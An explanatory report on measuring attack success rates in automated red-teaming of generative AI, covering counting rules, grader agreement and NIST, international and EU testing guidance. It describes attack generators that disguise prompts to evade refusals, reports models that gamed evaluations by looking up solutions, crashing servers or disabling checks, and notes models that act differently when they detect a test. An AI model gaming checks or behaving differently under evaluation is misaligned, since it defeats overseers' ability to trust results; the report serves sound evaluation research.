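# Validity and Reliability in Automated Red-Teaming for Misuse of Generative AI

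## The parts of an automated red-teaming test

Red-teaming means testing a plan, an organisation or a computer system by acting as its adversary. For generative AI, i.e. models that produce text, images or other content in response to a request (a prompt), it means deliberately trying to get output that the system should withhold. Automated red-teaming uses software for some or all of this work. A program, often a second language model, writes the hostile prompts, and a program may also grade the replies. The result is usually a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). Developers and researchers read it as a measure of misuse resistance, meaning how well a system and its safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to get harmful help from it. Safeguards are the technical measures that stop users from getting such help, e.g. training the model to refuse, filtering its replies or monitoring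 accounts.

### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency formed red teams to test the security of classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists to do much the same work.

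Red-teaming is less clearly defined in AI than in security, where a red team has a fairly definite job, such as getting into a particular network. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that the term sometimes concerns the security of the underlying model and increasingly also means provoking the model into undesired or incorrect responses. Participants at a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, summarised by the policy research centre CSET (2025), generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods and acknowledged that it had no best practices.

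Two papers illustrate the difference between human and automated red-teaming. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to converse with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. The workers produced 38,961 attacks and rated their own success on each from 0 to 4. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind automated both the attacks and the ratings. One language model wrote test questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) picked out the offensive answers. This second study mostly concerned offensive language and leaked data, not help with crimes or weapons, but tests of misuse resistance follow the same three stages.

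### Finding a flaw and measuring a rate

One verified harmful reply is enough to show that a system can fail, however many attempts it took and however odd the prompt was. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red-teaming as a type of "existence proof" and largely exempts it from its criticism of attack success rates. Finding no harmful reply is much less conclusive. CSET notes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and recommends treating its results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions.

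Estimating how often a system fails requires a sample, i.e. a set of attempts that represents a larger population of attempts. Suppose a tester draws 300 attempts at random from that population and none of them makes the system fail. The true failure rate could still be 1%, because at that rate 300 random attempts would produce no failures about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049).

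The choice of population matters at least as much as the size of the sample, as the results of Perez and colleagues show. They first asked a language model to write questions to put to someone. Of the half million questions it wrote, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply from the chatbot being tested. They then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply, and the most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time. The chatbot was the same throughout, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible" because the question-writing model had settled on one pattern that worked. The later run therefore explored a single flaw very thoroughly. The two rates describe different artificial populations of questions, and neither measures how often an ordinary user would get an offensive reply.

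Human testers have this problem too. In the data of Ganguli and colleagues, roughly 50 of the 300 or so workers supplied about 80% of the attacks, and some workers reused a template with a word or two changed. The main results held when Ganguli and colleagues re-analysed the data to allow for especially prolific or skilled workers, but the attacks still come largely from a small group of people with particular habits.

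Grading errors also affect a search for flaws differently than they affect a measured success rate. When a classifier raises many false alarms, Perez and colleagues advise using it only to find possible flaws, which people or other classifiers then check. A search can therefore tolerate false alarms, but in a success rate every unchecked false alarm adds to the count of successes.

### One test, step by step

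In an invented example of how the percentage is calculated, a developer wants its assistant to refuse all requests for instructions on folding paper figures, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

Before running any software, the testers have to say what they are testing and which kind of attacker they are testing it against. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes a set of questions for this, including what artefact is being evaluated, what threat model the exercise probes and what criteria define success. A threat model describes who the attacker is and what goals, access, knowledge and budget they have. In the example, the attacker is an anonymous user with ordinary chat access who wants a usable folding guide, knows nothing about the safeguards and gives up after five attempts at each figure.

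The testers write 100 base prompts. Each is a plain request for one origami figure ("How do I fold a paper crane?") and defines one goal of the attack. An attack generator, here a language model, then turns each base prompt into five disguised versions, for a total of 500 adversarial inputs. Some generators develop the disguises by trial and error on the system under test. Others do so on a different model, and the testers hope the disguises will also work on the system under test. The testers must specify in the threat model which of these methods is allowed.

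The inputs go to the target system, which includes the model, the developer's standing instructions, the limit on reply length and any filters. All of these affect the reply, as does the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. At most temperatures, the same input can produce a refusal one time and a folding guide the next.

A grader then marks each of the 500 replies as a success or a failure for the attacker. Many papers call the grader a "judge", and it may be a person, a simple rule that looks for certain words, a trained classifier, or a general language model with written instructions. In the example, the grader is a language model instructed to mark a reply as a success if the steps would really produce the figure in the base prompt. It marks 60 of the 500 replies as successes.

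A counting rule turns the 60 marks into a percentage. The marks are unevenly spread, with 11 on first attempts and all 60 confined to 24 of the 100 figures.

| Counting rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeed | 60 of 500 | 12% |
| Share of base prompts that succeed at the first attempt | 11 of 100 | 11% |
| Share of base prompts that succeed at least once in five attempts | 24 of 100 | 24% |

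All three figures correctly describe the same 500 replies. Since the attacker in the threat model has five attempts, the last rule fits, and the testers report an ASR of 24%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, when the usual figure is a share of attack goals. They call a rule that allows a single reply per goal "one-shot" and a rule that accepts the best of several "Top-1", and they treat each as an estimate of a different quantity in a wider population. If a report gives "24%" without the rule, readers cannot tell whether the system is weak or the attacker had many attempts.

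### Validity and reliability

The usefulness of such a percentage depends on the test's validity and reliability. Validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure and supports the conclusion people draw from it. Reliability is the extent to which the test gives consistent results across repeated runs, graders and samples. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which brought these ideas from the social sciences into the study of computer systems, compares reliability to precision in statistics (low variance) and validity to the absence of bias.

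A test can be reliable without being valid. *To be FAIR or RIGHT* (2026), a paper on research methods for learning technologies, gives the example of a survey that forces participants to answer in a certain way. Its results are highly repeatable but reveal nothing about the participants. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a red-teaming test that counts a reply as harmful whenever it contains the word "hibiscus", a definition that is precise but has no connection with safety. In the paper-folding test, a more likely mistake would be to use a grader that looks for the word "fold". Most refusals would contain it ("I can't help you fold paper figures"), so the test might report 96% on Monday and 97% on Tuesday for a system that refuses nearly everything.

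Conversely, a test can be right on average but vary widely between runs. Suppose the testers use an expert grader who makes no mistakes, but each run draws only five base prompts at random from a very large pool in which the true rate is 24%. About a quarter of the runs will report 0%, and about a third will report 40% or more. The average over many runs would be close to 24%, so the test is valid in the sense that it is unbiased, but a developer learns very little from a single run. Some people would hesitate to call such an unstable test valid, and Jacobs and Wallach note that a lack of reliability makes validity harder to assess.

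Validity also depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adopts the view of the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl that one validates inferences from a test, never the test by itself. The 24% supports the claim "under these settings, this generator obtained a folding guide for 24 of these 100 figures" with little further argument. The claim "this system is hard to misuse" needs much more evidence than that number.

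Researchers sort that evidence into the kinds below. Some definitions follow Jacobs and Wallach, and others follow Salaudeen and colleagues. The failures are invented examples for the paper-folding test. A construct, in the third row, is an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or misuse resistance.

| Kind of validity | Definition | How the test could fail |
|---|---|---|
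| Face | The results look plausible to an informed reader. | A model with no safeguards at all scores 0%. |
| Content | The items cover the whole subject and nothing outside it. | All 100 base prompts concern birds, or some ask only about the history of paper-folding. |
| Construct | The number reflects the abstract quality in question and not something else. | The system refuses every question about paper, so a low ASR reflects unhelpfulness. |
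| Convergent | The results agree with other, established measures of the same quality. | Skilled human testers with the same budget rank three systems in the reverse order. |
| Criterion | The results match or predict an outside standard that people can observe. | Systems with a low ASR give out as many folding guides in real use as the others. |
| External | The results hold in settings other than that of the test. | The ASR is 24% in English and 70% in another language. |

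*Application*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from the Stanford AIMS Lab, describes the failure in the third row as common. A model that refuses every request on a sensitive topic, including legitimate ones, does well on a test that records only refusals. The chapter recommends adding harmless requests and counting wrongful refusals too, much as a medical test has to give healthy people a negative result as well as detect the sick.

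Researchers group the kinds of validity differently. Jacobs and Wallach place face, content and convergent validity under construct validity, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), which examines the use of language models as graders, draws on their scheme. Salaudeen and colleagues keep content, criterion, construct and external validity separate because a claim about something directly measurable may need only content and external validity. A test that fails to capture an abstract quality can therefore still support a narrower claim. This approach suits red-teaming, where narrow claims are often useful to a developer and problems arise with broad ones.

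Reliability comes in fewer kinds than validity. The first is test-retest reliability, or consistency across repeated runs. To check it, testers run the same 100 base prompts again a week later and compare the two percentages. A gap between them may come from chance in the replies, from a generator that writes new disguises each time, or from a grader that marks the same reply differently. But Jacobs and Wallach warn that an apparent lack of test-retest reliability sometimes means that the thing being measured has changed, and a developer can update an online assistant between two runs without telling anyone.

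Consistency across items here means consistency across the base prompts. A simple check is the split-half method, which *Designing Psychometric Bias Measures for ChatBots* (2025) describes as giving a test in two halves and comparing the scores. If the odd-numbered figures give 13 successes out of 50 and the even-numbered ones give 11 out of 50, the success rates are similar (26% and 22%). If all 24 successes had fallen in one half, the overall success rate would depend heavily on which prompts the testers happened to write.

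The remaining kind of reliability is agreement between graders. Jacobs and Wallach leave it out of their scheme because they consider it less immediately relevant to quantitative methods. It is hard to ignore in automated red-teaming, where every success counted in the ASR is a grader's judgement about a piece of text.

### Agreement beyond chance

Counting how often two graders give the same mark is the obvious way to compare them, but it is badly misleading when nearly all replies are refusals, as is normal for a system with good safeguards. Suppose the developer of the paper-folding assistant strengthens its safeguards and repeats the test, and a language model and a human expert independently grade the same 500 replies.

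| | Expert: success | Expert: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: success** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Model: failure** | 8 | 482 | 490 |
| **Total** | 10 | 490 | 500 |

The grader and the expert agree on 484 of the 500 replies, or 96.8%, but each found ten successes and only two of these are the same. The high agreement comes almost entirely from obvious refusals. A broken grader that marked every reply as a failure would agree with the expert on 490 replies, or 98%, without detecting a single success.

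Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement would arise by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula as

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement that one would expect by chance. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the graders achieved, and the denominator is the most that they could have achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

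Pe is the agreement expected if each grader kept its overall success rate but assigned successes to replies at random. Both graders in the table mark 2% of replies as successes and 98% as failures. By chance, they would both mark a success in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of cases and both mark a failure in 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so Pe is 0.9608. Kappa is then (0.968 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.18. For the broken grader that never marks a success, Po and Pe are both 0.98, so kappa is exactly 0.

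Kappa can differ greatly even when raw agreement is the same. If the two graders had each marked 250 of the 500 replies as successes and again disagreed on 16, Po would still be 0.968, but Pe would fall to 0.5 and kappa would rise to 0.94. A kappa from a test in which half the attacks succeed is therefore not a substitute for one from a test in which hardly any do.

Kappa depends on how "chance" agreement is defined, and *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions in use. The simplest assumes that each grader tosses a fair coin, which fixes Pe at 0.5 whatever the data and would give 0.94 for the table above instead of 0.18. That seems far too generous when successes are rare, because it rewards the graders for recognising refusals. Cohen's version has also been criticised, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports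 growing use of an alternative by the statistician Gwet. If a tester publishes the four counts in the table, readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

There is also no natural threshold for a good kappa. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that uses these bands, describes them as arbitrary. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate 1,000 of their crowdworkers' attacks and computed Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters. With the original attacker included, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 once they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Among the three reviewers alone, the success-or-failure figure was 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues call this agreement "poor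 to fair", although 0.49 and 0.55 count as moderate on the Landis and Koch scale. People who read the same conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had worked, and the researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined. An automated grader trained on such ratings, or checked against them, has no firmer standard to meet.

Agreement between graders measures only their reliability. Two language models that both count any long reply as a success will agree almost perfectly, so kappa will be high, but the ASR they produce will be wrong.

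## What measurement guidance asks about evaluation validity

Since 2024, public bodies in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have published several documents on how to test AI systems. Most call for testers to justify what a test measures and record how they ran it. But the most detailed advice is about testing capability, or how well a model can perform a task. The guidance that covers red-teaming most fully contains little about how to check a red-team result. Anyone defending an attack success rate therefore has to borrow much of the advice from capability testing, and some of it means something different when applied to red-teaming.

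### Red-teaming in NIST's Generative AI Profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary measurement guidance. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (July 2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, is a companion to a more general framework from January 2023. It describes twelve risks, including confabulation (false statements that a model presents with confidence) and easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It then suggests a long series of actions, each labelled with the risks it addresses.

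Several of these actions amount to red-teaming for misuse. NIST suggests that organisations verify how a system handles requests that could lead to malicious or illegal use, including cyber-attacks and weapons creation, and that they regularly evaluate whether people can get around its safety measures. Another action calls for red-teaming to assess resilience against abuse, such as writing malicious code or more convincing phishing messages. None of these actions specifies how many attempts an attacker gets, who grades the replies or how to count successes. Two further actions come closer to measurement. They advise organisations to record the instructions they give to red-teamers and annotators, and to check that the people running exercises such as red-teaming did not help develop the same model.

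In an appendix, NIST distinguishes red-teaming by the general public, by experts, by a combination of both, and by people working together with generative AI. It notes that AI-led red-teaming can be more cost-effective than human red-teamers alone, and that people and AI may be suited to eliciting different types of harm. If so, a low success rate from an automated attacker does not show that skilled people would also fail. NIST also advises analysing red-team results further before an organisation bases decisions on them.

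Of NIST's suggested actions, MS-2.13-001 bears most directly on an attack success rate, though it does not mention red-teaming. In it, NIST suggests creating "measurement error models" for pre-release metrics to demonstrate their construct validity, and documenting any bias or variance. A measurement error model is a statistical description of how a reported number departs from the true one. Suppose that 10 of 100 replies from the paper-folding assistant contain a usable guide. The grader catches 8 of them but also marks 9 of the 90 harmless replies as successes. The test reports a success rate of 17% when the true rate is 10%, and an error model would show which mistakes produced the gap.

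NIST labelled MS-2.13-001 with confabulation, information integrity and harmful bias, but not with CBRN or information security, which are the labels on the action about circumventing safety measures. A security team that looked up only its own risks would find the advice to test the safeguards but miss the advice to test the metric. The omission may be accidental, since the wording covers pre-deployment metrics in general and a separate action with the CBRN label suggests evaluating new ways of measuring such risks. Still, the only example in MS-2.13-001 is hateful content, so a red-team tester has to work out alone what an error model for an attack success rate should contain.

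NIST wrote in 2024 that it expected to revise the profile. An anonymous reference page, *NIST AI 600-1*, records no change as of the first quarter of 2026, which is weak evidence that the original text is still current.

### Two guides to automated testing

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, released AI 800-2, a draft devoted to testing. It covers automated benchmarks, which are sets of test items that software runs and scores. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary and names technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI as the main audience. The draft covers three stages of evaluation: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March 2026,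 and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

The other guide is *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) dates it to 24 July 2026. The Network links government bodies from nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan, with the European Union. It wrote the guide for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build, and drew heavily on AI 800-2, whose initial draft it was still citing in July. The guide also has no legal force.

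The Network explicitly excludes "safeguard or 'red-team testing'", even when software does the testing. It also excludes the interpretation of results and uplift studies, which measure how much a system helps people complete a task. NIST's AI 800-2 limits its scope less strictly. It focuses on capabilities, but many of its practices also apply to other properties such as robustness, according to a passage from the draft quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Misuse has separate guidance, including the UK AI Security Institute's safeguard principles and NIST's AI 800-1. A second draft of AI 800-1 was open for comment until March 2025, according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024).

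### Stating the objective and choosing the items

Both guides start with the purpose of the test. The Network asks evaluators to decide why they are testing, define the construct precisely before they begin, and then explain why the chosen tasks and metrics capture it. For the paper-folding assistant, a workable definition would be "the share of origami figures for which an anonymous user with five attempts obtains a guide that produces the figure", because "misuse resistance" is too vague. The tester should also list what this definition leaves out, such as users who have weeks to spare or can combine several partial answers.

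The Network adds that evaluators should identify any components of the construct and measure them separately, or at least keep them from distorting the result. This matters for attack success rates because an assistant may fail to supply a usable folding guide either because it refuses or because it is bad at origami. If the grader accepts only guides that work, an incompetent model without safeguards could have the same low rate as a skilled model with excellent safeguards. To tell these cases apart, testers could put the plain requests to a version of each model without safeguards and see how often it produces a working guide.

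The objective also determines which statistic to report. The Princeton University researchers quote this line from the draft: "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". An average over all attempts would suit a question about typical users, but a determined attacker will look for whatever works best.

When evaluators choose an existing benchmark, the Network recommends that they inspect items by hand and record what the benchmark is claimed to measure and how well its construction supports that claim. They should also consider whether there are enough items and whether the items are diverse and suitably difficult. Evaluators can no longer use a "saturated" benchmark to rank the leading models, because those models all score about the same. This would happen in misuse testing if every system refused every item, and evaluators would then learn little about how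 the systems handle harder attacks.

Another concern in both guides is contamination, which occurs when a model was trained on the test items or others in the same format. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is in a capability test and safer than it is in a misuse test, where the developer may have trained it to refuse those particular prompts. The Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge the quality of the base prompts.

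### Designing the protocol

The protocol is the full set of procedures for a test, from the choice of items to the scoring. According to the Princeton University researchers, NIST's draft discusses four considerations for the protocol: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. The Network adopts the first three as its design principles and treats optimisation in a separate part on "capability elicitation".

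To make results comparable, the Network recommends using the same graders, criteria and written scoring rules for every model. It is more flexible about prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another and misrepresent what the second can do. The same problem arises with attacks. If testers develop their disguises on one assistant and use them unchanged on another, the second may look more resistant only because nobody tailored an attack to it.

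For external validity, the Network calls for test conditions close to those of actual use, with realistic prompts instead of contrived ones. Testers cannot apply this literally to red-teaming, which relies on contrived prompts. The sensible equivalent is to match the conditions of the attacker in the threat model. An attack that needs 10,000 automated queries is weak evidence of what an anonymous user could do, because the developer would have blocked the user's account long before the attack finished.

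Capability elicitation means bringing out abilities that a model has but does not show under its default settings. One legitimate step is to reword prompts so that the model refuses less often, because refusals interfere with measuring capability. Misuse tests measure the refusals themselves, so the same rewording is the attack. Much of the Network's advice on elicitation therefore applies to red-teaming almost unchanged, despite the exclusion.

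The Network's most useful advice is to use separate data for tuning and for reporting. It calls mixing the two one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items for manual experiments, a tuning set with 70–80% of the items, and an evaluation set with the remaining 20–30%, which evaluators do not use until the end.

A hypothetical example shows why the separation matters. Suppose testers try 20 versions of their attack generator, each of which would succeed on 24% of base prompts in the long run. They run every version on 100 prompts and report the best result. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will be about 32% on average, because the testers picked the luckiest version. On fresh prompts, that version would average about 24%. Similarly, a developer who tries 20 versions of a filter against one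 set of attacks and reports the lowest success rate tends to underestimate how often attacks get past the chosen filter.

But splitting the data makes the published figure less precise. When testers reserve a quarter of 100 base prompts for that figure, it rests on only 25. If the true rate is 24%, the standard error is then about 8.5 percentage points, so results anywhere from 7% to 41% would be unsurprising. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more. Many red-team benchmarks would need more prompts before testers could split them properly.

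Evaluators also have to record the settings that affect a model's replies. The Network's list includes the temperature, how much the model reasons before answering, and the provider that runs the model, since providers may serve the same model with different capabilities. Even at a temperature of zero, replies can vary for technical reasons, such as how a provider batches requests. Under an item that deals directly with misuse, evaluators should state whether the model's safeguards were on or off and why. If they tried to bypass the safeguards, they should document the methods and their effects.

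The Network also recommends running several trials per item and warns that how the results are combined changes what the test measures. It mentions averages, majority votes and "pass@k", which counts an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The 24% figure for the paper-folding test is a pass@k score. A majority vote would make little sense for that test, because an attacker needs only one usable guide, even if the model refuses the other four attempts.

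### Automated graders and cheating

The Network treats automated grading as a choice that evaluators have to justify. Software can only score what it can detect, so automating may push evaluators to measure what is easy to score instead of what they care about. In red-teaming, it is easy to score whether the model refused, but much harder to determine whether its reply would help someone do harm. A grader that only checks for refusals will count a page of useless text as a successful attack.

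When a language model does the grading, the Network asks for detailed scoring rules and a check against human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests considering several graders, calculating their agreement, and using statistical methods that combine a few human labels with many automated ones. A representative sample works well for a capability test, where right and wrong answers are both common, but it can be close to useless for a system with strong safeguards, where harmful replies are rare. If 10 of 500 replies are harmful and an expert checks 100 at random, the sample will contain two harmful replies on average, and about one sample in ten will contain none. The expert would learn that the grader recognises refusals. To find out whether it misses harmful replies, testers would have to search for extra examples and then account for the sample no longer being random.

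A high score may also come from cheating. NIST staff used an analysis tool to search transcripts of coding and cybersecurity tests. They found models that had looked up solutions on the internet, crashed servers instead of exploiting the intended weakness, or disabled the checks in a coding task. NIST sorts such cases into "solution contamination", where the model gets hold of the answer, and "grader gaming", where it exploits a gap in the scoring system. The Network recommends cutting off internet access when a test does not need it, isolating the test environment and scanning transcripts for signs of cheating.

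Grader gaming can also occur in automated red-teaming, but there the attack generator is more likely than the target model to game the grader. A generator that learns from the grader's scores will produce more of whatever is scored as a success, including prompts that draw harmless replies the grader mistakes for harmful ones. The success rate then rises even though the system is no less safe. Scanning the target model's transcripts for cheating may not reveal this, because the target has done nothing unusual, so someone has to read the replies that were scored as successes.

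The Network also warns that models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Evaluators should report any case in which a model mentions that it is being evaluated, but a model may also respond to such cues without mentioning them. For misuse tests, the concern is that a model may refuse more often during testing than in ordinary use. The test would then underestimate the attack success rate in ordinary use, and neither a perfect grader nor a larger sample would correct the error.

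### Reporting the result

The last stage of NIST's draft covers statistical analysis, data sharing and the wording of claims. According to the Princeton University researchers, the draft identifies two sources of variation in a benchmark score. A model may answer the same item differently each time, and a different sample of items would have given a different result. NIST acknowledges that other factors, such as prompt format, may add variation that the statistics do not capture. In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST proposes statistical models for quantifying the uncertainty.

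For an attack success rate, an error margin calculated from 100 base prompts covers at most the chance variation in prompts and replies. It does not cover the choice of attack generator, which may matter more than either. The draft's practice of making "qualified claims" helps because testers who follow it would name the generator along with the percentage.

NIST's draft also recommends considering results for individual items as well as totals, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Network asks evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and the grading model, together with the model version, the provider and the exact version of the test code. These logs would let another team regrade the old replies with a better grader. NIST argues for sharing transcripts, or at least details of the set-up, so that third parties can look for cheating and confirm that conditions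 were consistent. Sharing is harder for misuse tests, because the most informative transcripts are those in which the system gave dangerous help. Restricted access for qualified reviewers seems better than either publication or secrecy.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) sets out disclosure principles for developers, governments and independent researchers, which it presents as consistent with the advice of NIST and the Network.

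### A general method and a European requirement

NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. The draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), introduces a four-stage method that organisations can use to build assessments around their own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method produces a "TEVV-Athlon", in which AI systems go through a set of "Events" and "Tools". These generate data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts that the organisation wants to measure. An organisation worried about misuse could presumably make a red-team exercise one of its Events. This could improve on a single benchmark by giving the organisation several kinds of evidence about the same concept. For example, it could check whether a low attack success rate agrees with reports from real use.

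According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, the draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. If a company requires an attack success rate below 5% before release, its engineers will be tempted to block the attacks in the test before fixing anything else.

NIST is still working out how much of AI testing it can standardise. Its *Outline* of a proposed standard puts specific test methods in an appendix because they are diverse and, in some cases, immature.

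The European Union comes closest to a binding requirement. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. Developers can help show that they comply with the Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. The Network reports that Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

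In ordinary research usage, a test has internal validity if its result reflects what happened in the test and not a flaw in the method. A test whose grader counts refusals as successful attacks would lack it. Reproducibility is close to test-retest reliability, so a developer who keeps updating an online assistant would have to preserve the tested version so that the test could be repeated.

These three terms leave out construct validity, although one could read it into internal validity. The omission could matter because a repeatable test might show conclusively that a system refuses 98% of a set of prompts, both in the laboratory and in real use. If those prompts ask for harmless or freely available information, the result would still be weak evidence of misuse resistance. NIST's action on measurement error addresses this problem more directly, but following it is voluntary.

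### Objections to the NIST draft

The Princeton University researchers praise the structure of AI 800-2 and object mainly to its emphasis on capability. They want reliability to be a separate evaluation objective and an additional principle of protocol design. Their evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. They call the findings preliminary, and they used few benchmarks.

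They use "reliability" to mean whether an AI system performs consistently, copes with changed conditions, recognises when it is likely to fail and avoids severe failures. This property of the system differs from the reliability of a test, although repeated runs provide evidence about both. The two are easy to confuse in a misuse test because an inconsistent system also produces an unstable success rate.

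Their argument for repeated runs is particularly strong when the system faces an attacker. For example, two paper-folding assistants, tested once on each of 100 figures, could both have an expected attack success rate of 20%. One always gives out the guide for the same 20 figures and never for the rest, while the other gives out any guide with a probability of one in five, independently at each attempt. With five attempts per figure, the rate stays at 20% for the consistent assistant but rises to about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) for the erratic one. The developer of the consistent assistant can also fix the 20 known weaknesses, whereas the developer of the erratic one has no particular figures to fix. NIST's draft misses this difference because it treats the number of trials mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

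The Princeton researchers also found that errors in a benchmark's answer key can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. In a customer-service benchmark, agents that solved a task correctly but were marked wrong looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores improved for nearly all agents. They also recommend reporting worst cases, because an average hides the difference between a trivial failure and a catastrophic one. An attack success rate has the same weakness when it counts a vague hint and a complete set of instructions as one success each.

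A coalition of 18 civil-society organisations led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) raised different concerns in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The coalition argues that evaluators make the most consequential decisions at the start, when they choose what to measure, and that a well-run test can miss the most important harms if they choose poorly. It asks NIST to include tests for discrimination in the objectives for high-stakes uses and to support benchmarks for fields such as housing, lending and employment. These proposals have little to do with misuse, but the reasoning about what to measure also applies to the choice of base prompts.

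Two of the coalition's practical points apply directly to automated red-teaming. NFHA used automated scoring to test how language models recommend houses, and found that manual checks of the raw data were essential for catching fabrications and faulty prompt templates that the scoring had missed. The coalition therefore recommends human review, red-teaming and field testing alongside automated benchmarks in high-stakes domains. NFHA also encountered "endpoint volatility", the risk that a provider withdraws the model used as the grader. If a developer tracks an attack success rate over several years, a change of grader could look like a change in safety. Regrading a sample of old replies with the new grader would show how much of the change came from the grader.

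In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons asks NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a separate domain of evaluation, partly because insurers and regulators increasingly rely on test results.

When NIST released the draft, it said it did not plan to publish the feedback, so a final version may be the only public response. The Network's July document gives some indication of how the proposals were received elsewhere. It refers readers to the Princeton group's paper on the reliability of AI agents, but only for tests outside the document's scope, and it still advises evaluators to balance the number of trials against their budget. Its view that automated tests work best alongside manual methods matches the civil-society coalition's.

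| Document | Status and date | What it asks about validity | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 600-1 | Voluntary; July 2024 | Model the measurement error of pre-deployment metrics and demonstrate construct validity | Covered, with few details on measurement |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft; January 2026 | Define objectives, choose suitable benchmarks, document the protocol, report uncertainty and qualify claims | Not the focus, though many practices also apply to robustness |
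| Network best practice | Guidance; July 2026 | Define the construct, separate tuning from evaluation data, check graders against people and keep full logs | Out of scope |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft; August 2026 | Build an assessment around the organisation's objectives and measurement concepts | Depends on the tests an organisation chooses |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Voluntary code linked to binding law; July 2025 | Demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | Required by the AI Act for models with systemic risk |

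## What guidance asks about resistance to misuse

Two official documents deal with misuse directly. NIST AI 800-1 is a draft on managing the risk that people will use powerful models to do harm. The other, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, sets out principles for judging whether safeguards work. Both documents encourage developers to attack their own safeguards before relying on them, but give far less advice on checking the software that generates the attacks or grades the replies.

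### Misuse risk as marginal risk

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second public draft of AI 800-1. Its voluntary guidelines are mainly for developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could do well at tasks that seriously threaten public safety or national security. The misuse it covers includes developing weapons, mounting cyber-attacks, and generating sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. It does not cover accidents.

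NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. It limits the draft to marginal risk, the additional or new risk a model introduces, so developers have to compare a model with the tools that malicious people already have. The paper-folding assistant's attack success rate of 24% is not enough to determine its marginal risk. The assistant adds very little risk if every library has a good book on origami, but even a 2% rate could matter a great deal if nobody has ever published instructions for folding the figures.

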